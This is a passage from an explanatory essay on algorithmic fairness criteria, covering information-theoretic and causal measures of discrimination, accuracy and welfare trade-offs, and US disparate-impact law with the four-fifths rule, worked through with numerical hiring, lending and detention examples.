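| A | South | 250 | 0 |
| B | North | 250 | 0 |
| B | South | 250 | 250 |

Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, so I(Ŷ;S) is zero. Within each district, however, the decision reveals the applicant's group with certainty, so I(Ŷ;S|T) is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two groups. Any applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group and lived in the same district.

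*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives a more realistic version. An advertiser shows an advertisement for a software job to men whose coding skills are above a threshold and to women whose skills are below it. Half of each sex sees the advertisement, but none of the highly skilled women do. The paper calls this kind of hidden influence masked disparity.

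Even an experiment that randomly put names typical of group A or group B on applications could miss this discrimination. Each set of names would have an acceptance rate of 50%, because the effects in the two districts cancel out. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) reject criteria based on average effects because half of the people could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefit from it.

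Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, note that such effects rarely cancel exactly unless someone has arranged it. But a penalty on I(Ŷ;S) pushes training toward cancellation, because any set of decisions with matching group averages avoids the penalty. Mutual information is also low when the effects nearly cancel. If 60% of each group lived in the north, the acceptance rates would be 60% and 40% and the mutual information 0.029 bits, as in the original hiring example, while I(Ŷ;S|T) would still be 1 bit.

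The meaning of T matters too. If the firm tossed a coin for each applicant and accepted members of A on heads and members of B on tails, the table would be the same, with heads and tails in place of north and south. But everyone would have the same chance, and Dutta and colleagues accept that such randomisation could even protect people from discrimination.

### Two protected attributes

T may itself be a protected attribute. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, men and women have equal acceptance rates, and so do black and white people. But the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man. For the two attributes together,

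I(Ŷ;S,T) = I(Ŷ;T) + I(Ŷ;S|T) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to the work of Kimberlé Crenshaw, who analysed failed employment lawsuits by black women. The women could not establish sex discrimination, because their employers had not treated white women the same way, or race discrimination, because they had not treated black men that way either.

A firm can treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, but just ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone would add about 0.05 nats to the measured mutual information, two and a half times the value in the hiring example.

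Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the product to be small for every subgroup in a chosen class. In their example, the product for black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size makes the check feasible with a moderate sample, but it gives small subgroups little protection. If a firm selects half of all applicants and nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the product is only 0.005.

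Finding the worst-treated subgroup is a prediction problem, because the auditor is looking for a simple rule that predicts the decisions from the protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is computationally hard in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "black and female". But ordinary learning methods often solve such problems in practice, so they use these methods in a training procedure with two players. Over many rounds, an auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and a learner retrains the model to reduce the violations found so far. The final classifier uses a model chosen at random from all the rounds.

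Kearns and colleagues tested the procedure on the 1,994 US communities in the crime dataset, with 18 protected attributes related to race. The model predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. They report that the model could approximately equalise false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and still make useful predictions, but they measured this on the training data.

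*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a later study by Kearns and colleagues, which found that common methods, including adversarial debiasing, often meet limits for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

### A gap that group membership did not cause

Dependence can also appear when S has no influence on the decision. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 people, half of whom would pass a skills test, and the firm accepts everyone who passes. A recruitment agency sends the firm everyone from group A, but only the 250 people from group B who would pass.

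The firm accepts 250 of the 500 people it sees from A (50%) and all 250 from B. The mutual information is 0.25 bits, nearly nine times the value in the original hiring example. Yet the firm would have made the same decision about each of these people if they had belonged to the other group, because it looks only at the test.

The dependence arises because the agency used both group and test result to decide whom to send. This makes being sent a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Baer and colleagues explain that causes that are independent in the whole population can be dependent among people with the same value of the collider.

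The parity gap favours group B, although the agency discriminated against B. To equalise its selection rates, the firm would have to reject people from B who had passed or accept people from A who had failed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that arrests and loan pre-screening also determine which people a model evaluates, so a model can satisfy a fairness criterion among those people even if the process that selected them was unfair.

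Separation can produce the same false alarm. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a lender predicts repayment from the interest rate alone, which is unrelated to race. Half of each group has a low rate. Everyone with a low rate repays, but at a high rate only group A does. The lender predicts repayment only for people with low rates, who make up half of A's repayers and all of B's. The model violates separation because repayment is a collider, meaning that race and the interest rate both affect it, so the two become correlated among repayers. Baer and colleagues conclude that separation does more harm than good in most cases of interest.

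### Counterfactual fairness

A causal diagram shows which variables influence which others. This one describes a firm that uses a coding test and applicants' addresses:

```
ability  →  coding test  →  decision
                 ↑              ↑
                 S     →     address
```

Suppose ability is 0 or 1, with equal chances in both groups, and nobody observes it directly. A person's coding test score is their ability, plus one point for members of group A because their schools taught the material.

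Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group s, and every other group s′,

P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X=x, S=s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | X=x, S=s).

Here Ŷ_{S←s′} is the decision the person would have received if their group had been s′. To calculate it, an analyst infers background factors from what is known about the person, sets S to s′, and recalculates everything that S influences.

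An applicant from group B with a score of 1 must have an ability of 1, and would have scored 2 in group A. If the firm accepts only people who score 2, its rule is unfair, because it rejects this applicant but would have accepted the same person in group A. The firm would be counterfactually fair if it ignored addresses, subtracted the extra point from group A's scores and accepted everyone with an ability of 1, though it would need to know each applicant's group.

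Kusner and colleagues give an insurance example in which leaving out S creates the unfairness. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but do not drive more aggressively. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that race. A linear model that includes both race and car colour separates the two reasons for choosing red, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

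They tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam, earlier grades, race and sex. They believed race and sex influenced all the other variables, so their fair models could not use any of these variables directly. One model inferred each student's "knowledge" as a hidden cause of the scores. Another used the difference between each score and the score predicted from race and sex alone.

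| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All information | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences from predicted scores | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model with all the information. Kusner and colleagues also checked how the ordinary models' predictions changed when they altered a student's race or sex in their causal model. Changing race affected the predictions, but changing sex hardly did. This check assumed that the causal model was correct, so it could not reveal errors in it.

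The method based on differences treats the whole average gap between groups as an effect of race and sex. This assumes that the background factors, U, are independent of S. That assumption, which is built into the causal diagram, is close to the assumption of equal innate potential that Hertweck and colleagues identified as underlying statistical independence.

The same assumption connects causal influence to mutual information. Dutta and colleagues measure the total influence of S by I(Ŷ;S|U), which is zero exactly when the model is counterfactually fair. If U is independent of S, then

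I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Ŷ;S|U).

Therefore, if the true mutual information is above zero, S must influence the decision, but if it is zero, S may or may not influence it. The recruitment agency's applicants do not contradict this inequality, because the agency selected them in a way that made ability and group dependent.

### Permitted paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids S from influencing the decision, even through a coding test that measures skills the job requires. Path-based criteria allow influence through some variables. In the diagram, a firm might argue that the coding test is legitimate but the address is not. An analyst would then change S only along the path through the address, keep the coding test score as it is, and see whether the decision changes.

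*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) discusses several causal criteria that measure discrimination at the group level, unlike counterfactual fairness, which applies to individuals. One forbids "unresolved discrimination", in which the protected attribute influences the outcome along a path with no permitted variable on it. Another forbids "proxy discrimination", in which the influence passes through a named proxy.

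Dutta and colleagues found a case that such rules miss. Suppose the firm has a second test that measures ability without the extra point. The firm subtracts that score from the coding test score and accepts everyone with a difference of 1. The subtraction removes ability and leaves only the extra point, so the firm accepts everyone from A and nobody from B. The only path from S to the decision runs through the coding test, which is permitted, so the decision satisfies the path-based criterion. But the decision carries 1 bit of information about group, while the coding test alone carries only 0.5 bits.

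### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

To deal with such cases, Dutta and colleagues divide up the information itself. They call the features that the job requires critical, and treat dependence that these features explain as exempt. If C stands for the critical features, partial information decomposition splits what C and the decision together reveal about group into four parts, none of them negative:

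I(S;(Ŷ,C)) = Uni(S:Ŷ|C) + Uni(S:C|Ŷ) + Red + Syn.

Uni(S:Ŷ|C), the unique information in the decision, is information about group that the decision contains and C does not. The redundant information, Red, is in both. The synergistic information, Syn, appears only when someone sees the decision and C together. The parts also satisfy

I(Ŷ;S) = Uni(S:Ŷ|C) + Red,

I(Ŷ;S|C) = Uni(S:Ŷ|C) + Syn.

In the example of the two districts, with T as C, neither the decision nor the district alone gives any information about group, but together they determine it completely, so the whole bit of information is synergistic.

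These equations do not determine the four parts, so one of them needs its own definition. Dutta and colleagues use

Uni(S:Ŷ|C) = min over Q of I_Q(S;Ŷ|C),

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that leave two tables unchanged, the one relating S to Ŷ and the one relating S to C. The minimum removes as much synergy as those two tables allow.

Suppose two firms rate applicants by adding their scores on a coding test and an aptitude test. Coding ability and general knowledge each contribute 0 or 1 point, independently and with equal probability. Only the coding test is critical. Members of group A get an extra point on the coding test at one firm and on the aptitude test at the other.

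At both firms, 25% of group B score 0, 50% score 1 and 25% score 2, and everyone in A is one point higher. Scores of 0 and 3 reveal a person's group. The other 75% of applicants score 1 or 2, which leaves odds of two to one and 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.311 bits at both firms, but its parts differ:

| Information about group (bits) | Extra point on coding test | Extra point on aptitude test |
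|---|---|---|
| I(R;S) | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Redundant (exempt) | 0.311 | 0 |
| Unique (non-exempt) | 0 | 0.311 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0.189 |
| I(R;S\|C) | 0 | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the scores and applicants' groups could not tell these firms apart. The coding test explains all of the dependence between score and group at the first firm, but none of it at the second, where the test is unrelated to group.

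Conditional mutual information also separates the two firms, but it can indicate discrimination where there is none. Suppose a firm ignores a coding test that favours group A and judges applicants' ability accurately from samples of their code. Group has no influence on its decisions. But among people who scored 1 on the test, those from A have an ability of 0 and those from B an ability of 1, so I(Ŷ;S|C) is 0.5 bits. All of this information is synergistic, so the unique information is correctly zero.

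Unique information also misses some discrimination, and not only in the cases of exact cancellation that Dutta and colleagues emphasise. Suppose long experience is a critical feature, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have it. The same shares live in the north of the city, and experience and address are unrelated within each group. A firm ignores experience and selects everyone in the north. Its decisions have the same relationship to group as experience does, so the definition counts all 0.029 bits of mutual information between decisions and group as redundant and therefore exempt. I(Ŷ;S|C) is 0.028 bits, so it does detect the problem.

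Dutta and colleagues' full measure closes this gap by using the background factors:

M = min over U_a, U_b of Uni((S,U_a):(Ŷ,U_b)|C),

where U_a and U_b are any division of those factors into two sets. They prove that it has six properties they consider desirable. For instance, it is zero when S has no influence, and it never rises when a firm adds a feature to the critical list. They acknowledge that other measures could have the same properties.

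At both firms that add two test scores, the total influence of S is 1 bit, because anyone who knew a person's ability and knowledge could work out their group from the score. Differences in ability and knowledge mask 0.689 bits of this, leaving 0.311 bits visible in the scores. The measure M is zero when the extra point is on the coding test and 1 bit when it is on the aptitude test.

### Experiments with the decomposition

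Calculating M requires the true causal model, so Dutta and colleagues first used simulated data. In one test, a neural network decides who sees an advertisement for a reporter's job, and S is whether a person is a native English speaker. Native speakers get one extra point on a critical score for writing and one on a non-critical score based on browsing history. A third score measures distance from the job. Past decisions were positive when the three scores added up to at least 1.

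Without a penalty, the network matched the past decisions about 99% of the time and reproduced their bias. A penalty on I(Ŷ;S) reduced the non-exempt influence, but it lowered accuracy much more than a penalty on unique information did because it also removed the exempt influence. A penalty on I(Ŷ;S|Y) changed little because it conditions on the past decisions, which were themselves biased.

No penalty was best in every test. When a critical feature masked the discrimination, the penalties on I(Ŷ;S) and unique information did not detect it, but the penalty on I(Ŷ;S|C) reduced it. When past decisions were unbiased, the penalty on I(Ŷ;S|C) falsely detected discrimination, made the network much less accurate, and slightly increased the actual non-exempt influence. The penalty on unique information hardly affected accuracy in that test.

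Dutta and colleagues also used *Adult*, with working hours as the only critical feature. Penalising I(Ŷ;S) left more dependence on sex among people with similar hours than in the predictions overall. Penalising unique information selectively reduced the unique part of this dependence. But nobody knows the true causal model for these data, so the synergistic part could be masked discrimination or a false alarm.

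Later work applies the decomposition to other problems. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* replaces C with the recorded outcome, Y. With this change, in the original hiring example, where separation holds, all 0.029 bits between decision and group are redundant with the work trial, and the 0.095 bits that violate sufficiency are unique to the trial. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) considers models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same definition of unique information to study how language models reason.

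Recent results suggest that the decomposition may be hard to extend to many sources of information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) report inconsistencies, and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports an impossibility result for the standard way of arranging the parts. Dutta and colleagues need only two sources because they treat all the critical features as one source. A firm therefore cannot use their method to find how much of the exempt dependence each critical feature accounts for.

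### What data cannot settle

The main objection to causal criteria is that people can disagree about the causal diagram and may have no way to test it. The firm that accepted group A from the north and group B from the south looked like an extreme case of discrimination, but it could have been selecting nurses. Suppose half of each group are nurses who live near their group's hospital, in the north for A and in the south for B, and everyone else lives at the opposite end of the city from their group's nurses. The firm has then accepted exactly the nurses. A nurse from A who had been born into B would have lived in the south and still been accepted.

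Both stories produce the same table of groups, districts and decisions. Dutta and colleagues use a pair of causal models like these to prove that no measure based only on the distribution of the observed data can satisfy all six of the properties they propose. An auditor who learned about the hospitals could resolve this case, but Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations behind counterfactual claims generally cannot be tested, even by experimenting on every variable. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional, and point to a method that requires approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

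It is also unclear what it means to change someone's race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that an analyst must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Ritov and colleagues show that keeping everything else the same may be impossible. In their example, if a gay woman had been a man, she could not have kept both her sexual orientation and the sex of the people she is attracted to.

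Kusner and colleagues reply that "changing race" is shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which are possible. For instance, researchers can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. This reply works well for an employer's reaction to a name, but much less well for the law-school model, where race stands for a lifetime of influences on a student's grades.

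An independence test avoids these problems because it requires only a table of decisions and groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that little is lost by using it instead of a counterfactual test, because any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies independence, and any algorithm that satisfies independence can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. The two-district example supports the rejection if group does not affect where people live, because the firm's decisions are then independent of group, yet each decision would change if the applicant's group were different.

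Rosenblatt's experiments are harder to dismiss because, on several datasets, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and more efficient than three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness. The simple methods preserve the order of people within each protected group. Requiring this along with equal selection rates would rule out the software advertisement, which reached the less skilled women and skipped the more skilled ones. An advertiser would need a measure that ranks skill correctly within each sex, but not a causal model of why men's and women's scores differ.

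## The view that accuracy and consequences should decide

Independence, conditional parity and causal tests all restrict how a decision may relate to group membership. Other researchers instead judge a decision rule by how often it errs and by its effects on people. They treat dependence between the decision Ŷ and the protected attribute S as, at most, a reason to investigate further.

### The least error that independence allows

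A perfect predictor violates independence whenever base rates differ between groups. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculated how much error a firm must therefore accept to satisfy independence.

Suppose that 300 of the 500 applicants in group A and 200 of the 500 in group B would pass the work trial, so the base rates p_A and p_B are 60% and 40%. The firm selects the same share q of each group. If it selects 250 people from A, at least 50 of its decisions there must be wrong, because 300 would pass. In general, a group's error rate e is at least the distance between its base rate and its selection rate:

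e_A ≥ |p_A − q| and e_B ≥ |p_B − q|.

Adding the two gives

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − q| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|.

The error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one group's must be 10% or higher, however good the firm's data. A firm with perfect foresight could reach this limit by selecting 250 people from each group, rejecting 50 from A who would pass and accepting 50 from B who would fail.

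The bound doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If B made up 5% of applicants and the firm selected 60% of everyone, its overall error rate could be as low as 1%, but the error rate in B would then be 20%.

If the firm tolerates a parity gap of Δ, the minimum falls to |p_A − p_B| − Δ. Zhao and Gordon tested this on *Adult*, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in their version have high incomes. They trained a neural network against an adversary trained to infer sex from the network's internal representation. The last column shows the minimum their formula gives for each result.

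| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Men's plus women's error rates | Parity gap | Minimum sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.189 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 0.113 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 0.032 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 0.028 | 16.9% |

The network's errors were always far above the minimum. Even without an adversary, their sum exceeded the 19.7% that exact independence requires, so the bound alone does not show that independence would make this model less accurate. A weight of 5 removed 83% of the parity gap and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. The theorem is a serious objection to independence where prediction is nearly perfect, but it is little help in estimating how much accuracy an ordinary model would lose.

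The results on *Adult* also show that equal selection rates need not bring equal accuracy. The gap between men's and women's error rates was 11.5 percentage points without the adversary and 11.2 with the strongest one. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) suggests aiming directly for equal error rates, since a perfect predictor achieves them even when base rates differ.

### One threshold for everyone

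Errors also differ in what they cost. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, considered courts that decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Let p(x) be the probability that a defendant with features x would commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. If d(x) is 1 for detention and 0 for release, the average net benefit is

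E[d(X)(p(X) − c)].

Detaining someone adds to this average only if p(x) exceeds c. The best rule therefore detains everyone above c and releases everyone below it, whatever their group. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, c is 50%.

Under independence, the court must detain the same share of each group. Its best option is to detain the riskiest people in each, so the risk thresholds will differ unless the two risk distributions match at the cutoff.

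The same argument applies to hiring, where the firm wants the people most likely to pass. Suppose its applicants have these chances:

| Chance of passing | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 50 |
| 60% | 150 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 150 |
| 20% | 50 | 200 |

A single threshold of 50% selects 350 people from A and 150 from B, and 350 of these 500 people would pass. The selection rates are 70% and 30%, so the parity gap is 40 percentage points, twice the difference in base rates. The mutual information is 0.12 bits.

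To fill the same 500 jobs at equal rates, the firm would replace 100 people from A who each have a 60% chance of passing with 100 people from B who each have a 40% chance. Of the people replaced, 60 would have done the job well, compared with 40 of their replacements, so the firm would lose 20 successful workers. The error rate in each group would rise from 30% to 34%. An applicant from A with a 60% chance of passing would have a one-in-three chance of selection, while an applicant from B with a 40% chance of passing would have a two-in-three chance.

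For detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the trade-offs with data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a risk model that did not use race and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. "Low risk" below means the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
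|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

However, the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, a mutual information of about 0.04 bits between race and detention. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%.

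Equalising the detention rates means raising the threshold for Black defendants and lowering it for white ones. Some Black defendants go free, including some who would not have reoffended, and low-risk white defendants are jailed instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that Black communities may also be worse off, because most victims of violent crime know the offender and most such crime occurs within racial groups. If the harms and benefits fall mainly within each community and are about the same for everyone, the single threshold is best for each community.

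Those are large assumptions. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining Black defendants might harm society more than detaining other defendants, which could justify a separate threshold. They also allow for separate standards when resources are limited or when decisions affect other people, for example when a diverse student body benefits all students.

The effect of a single threshold also depends on how accurate the scores are. In Broward County, women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A court that applied one threshold to these scores would be stricter with women than with men of the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore want risk models to use sex where it improves accuracy.

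Scores can also hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In their example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. The official gives Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores everything known about individual white defendants and scores them all at 20%. With a threshold of 30%, the court detains only Black defendants. The scores are correct on average for each group and the threshold is the same, yet the rule is plainly unfair, and a test of independence would detect the discrimination.

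### Measuring the trade-off

A firm can also choose a point between the single threshold and full independence. Each parity gap has a highest achievable accuracy, and these points form a frontier. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that the best rules along the whole frontier use a separate threshold for each group, whether the fairness method changes the data, the training or the final decisions. The frontier depends on how the chances of success are distributed within each group, so an auditor can estimate how far a system is from the frontier without building a better system.

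Wilms and Heitz tried this on *Adult* with a logistic regression that did not use sex. They tested 10,000 pairs of thresholds for men and women on 40,222 records and compared the best pairs with PF-SMG, a method that trains models to balance accuracy against the parity gap. The best pairs gave a clearly better trade-off. PF-SMG had no access to sex, so it could not set two thresholds directly, but when Wilms and Heitz examined its decisions at a gap of about 0.05, they found that it had approximated separate thresholds using features related to sex. Removing sex from a model's inputs therefore does not guarantee that men and women face the same standard. Wilms and Heitz call this an anecdotal observation and leave the question of how general it is to later work.

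### Levelling down

A firm can close a gap between groups by helping the worse-off group or harming the better-off one. Philosophers call the second method levelling down when it helps nobody. In the extreme case, the firm rejects every applicant, which makes I(Ŷ;S) zero and leaves both groups with nothing.

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2023) study when a concern for fairness could justify it. They measure fairness by the difference between two groups' error rates, not by independence. Their frontier contains every pair of error rates for which no alternative would lower both rates and narrow the difference between them.

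The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs. Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group's best algorithm gives that group a lower error rate than the other group. Otherwise they are "group-skewed", which can happen when a hospital has more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. Raising both groups' error rates can be on the frontier only when the inputs are group-skewed, because then the only way to narrow the gap between the groups' error rates further may be to make predictions worse for everyone.

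If the algorithm can use each person's group, it can set the two groups' error rates separately. Suppose a hospital's lowest possible error rates are 10% for Blue patients and 50% for Red patients. The frontier then runs from this point to 50% for both groups, and moving along it raises the error rate for Blue patients without lowering it for Red patients. Someone who wants the fewest errors would choose the 10% and 50% rates, while someone who cares only about the gap between the groups would choose 50% for both.

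Wilms and Heitz simulate a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and does equal harm to those who do not. To narrow the difference in average benefit between two groups, the optimal rule first treats everyone in the better-off group, including people the treatment will probably harm. It then withholds treatment from the members of that group most likely to benefit. Independence avoids this problem because, when the target is equal selection rates, the optimal rule always selects the people with the highest chances of success in each group.

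Equalising selection rates need not mean levelling down either. In the hiring example, it moved 100 jobs from A to B. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes a way to separate levelling down from this kind of transfer. A planner first discards any policy if another would make one group better off without making the other worse off, and then picks the least unfair remaining policy. Mutual information could serve as the measure of unfairness in the second step. The first step would rule out rejecting everyone, and also equalising treatment in the congenital disease case, but it would keep the rule that hires 250 people from each group.

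A later version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) reports that common fairness criteria typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that another policy would serve all the goals at stake better. That is a good reason to check for better alternatives before enforcing a criterion. But this finding does not apply to every rule that satisfies independence, as the hiring example shows.

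### Loans that harm the borrower

So far, selection has counted as a benefit to the person selected. A loan that the borrower cannot repay is not one. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what lending does to a group's credit scores. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change in the borrower's score is

c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The bank's expected profit has the same form with its own gains and losses.

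Suppose repayment raises a score by 50 points and default lowers it by 100. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits only above 80%. Group B has 100 people, of whom 20 would repay with a probability of 90%, 30 with 70% and 50 with 50%. If the bank lends to the likeliest repayers first, the average score in the group changes as follows:

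| Share of B receiving loans | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +7.0 |
| 50% | +8.5 |
| 80% | +1.0 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

A moderate increase in lending helps group B, because the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require. But if group A is much larger and the bank profitably lends to 90% of its members, equal selection rates could push lending in B to 90% as well, and the average score in B would fall. Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. A bank with no fairness constraint never lowers it, provided the bank's break-even point is at least as high as the borrowers', as it is here. They also identify conditions under which equal selection rates cause a decline but equal opportunity does not. Their experiments with US credit scores from 2003 agreed with the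 theory.

They suggest that a lender with a reliable model of these effects could target them directly. In the example, it would lend to 50% of group B, giving up some profit to avoid loans that are likely to hurt the borrower.

This is a sound warning against assuming that more selections always help, but the model covers only a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no average effect on a person's score. The conclusion may change over a longer period. Liu and colleagues cite work by Hu and Chen in which equal selection rates in a temporary labour market lead to lasting equality in the permanent one.

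### Equal decisions with unequal benefits

Even when selection helps people on average, the same selection rate can benefit one group more than another. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) assigns a value to each combination of recorded outcome and decision and compares the groups' average values.

In their example, a college admits 80% of each group, so I(Ŷ;S) is zero. Among those admitted, 90% of the standard group complete their degrees, compared with 70% of the protected group. If completing a degree is worth 170,000 and every other result is worth nothing, the average difference per applicant is

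170,000 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 27,200.

If students who drop out also have a debt of 60,000, the difference rises to 36,800. Without the debt, admitting every applicant from the protected group would still leave a disadvantage of 3,400, so the college would also have to help more of them finish.

Independence of Ŷ and S therefore does not rule out disadvantage. Fadina and Schmidt prove that joint independence of the pair (Y,Ŷ) from S does, as long as each result has the same value in both groups. All four combinations of outcome and decision then occur equally often in each group, so the averages must match. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

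I(Y,Ŷ;S) = I(Y;S) + I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0.

Joint independence requires both terms to be zero, since neither can be negative. The first is zero only when base rates are equal, and the second only when separation holds. A firm can reduce the second term by changing its decisions, but the first depends on the applicants and the records, so no decision rule can achieve joint independence when base rates differ. Joint independence is also stricter than necessary, because differences in several outcomes may offset one another.

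Small departures from equality can matter if the stakes are high. Fadina and Schmidt show that any nonzero difference in these probabilities can allow an arbitrarily large disadvantage, but only because they don't limit how much an outcome can be worth. If the relevant differences in value are at most K and the differences in probability at most ε, the disadvantage cannot exceed 3εK. For the college with student debt, K is 230,000, so if the probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, the disadvantage is at most 6,900.

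### When the labels are unfair

Supporters of independence can reply that all these calculations assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose 300 people in each group can do the job, but supervisors failed 100 of the capable people in group B, so the records show only 200 there. A model that predicts the records perfectly would reject those 100 people, and none of these rejections would count as errors. If a model instead selected all 300 capable people in each group, it would make no real mistakes but have a measured error rate of 20% in B. Zhao and Gordon's bound still holds for the true outcomes, but the minimum error is then zero because the true base rates are equal.

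If bias explains only part of the difference and supervisors wrongly failed b people from B, copying the records causes b real errors, while any rule that satisfies independence causes at least 100 − b. The best such rule therefore makes fewer real errors than copying the records only if bias accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

The firm also has to find the people whose records are wrong. Suppose again that all 100 missing passes are due to bias, but that the features don't distinguish those people from the other 200 recorded as failing. If the firm selects 100 of these 300 at random, about 33 will be capable and 67 will not. Real errors in B rise from 100 to about 133, but a capable applicant's chance of selection in B rises from 67% to 78%, compared with 100% in A. Whether independence has improved matters therefore depends on whether we count errors or look at capable people's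 chances. In Kamishima and colleagues' experiment with known fair labels, an independence penalty did improve accuracy, but the features in that experiment revealed how the bias worked.

Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk of Black defendants. They propose choosing a better label, such as arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected. Where such a label exists, a threshold based on it corrects the bias more precisely than equal selection rates do. The case for independence is stronger where no better label is available and there is good evidence that bias explains most of the gap. Mismeasurement also weakens the warning about lending. If the 50 people in group B with a recorded repayment chance of 50% really had a chance of 70%,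 lending to 90% of the group would raise its average score by 10.5 points instead of lowering it by 1.5.

The reply fails when the records are accurate but reflect an unjust past. A borrower who defaults because discrimination made them poor still ends up with the debt and a lower credit score.

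## What discrimination law requires

Under United States law, the hiring firm's selection rates of 60% and 40% are a reason to examine its model, but they do not prove discrimination. The firm can win the case without making its decisions independent of group. European Union law is similar but has no numerical rule of thumb.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and a claim of it requires intent. A firm would be liable if it set its model to lower group B's scores, or if it selected by address in order to exclude group B.

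Disparate impact arises when a practice that looks neutral, such as a test, falls more heavily on one group without a good enough reason, even if no one intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the company lost because both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately and neither was significantly related to doing the job.

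### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for detecting disparate impact. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The hiring firm fails this test because group B's rate is 0.67 of group A's. To pass while still selecting 500 people, it would have to take at least 223 from B and at most 277 from A. A split of 223 and 277 would leave a parity gap of 11 percentage points and a mutual information of about 0.008 bits.

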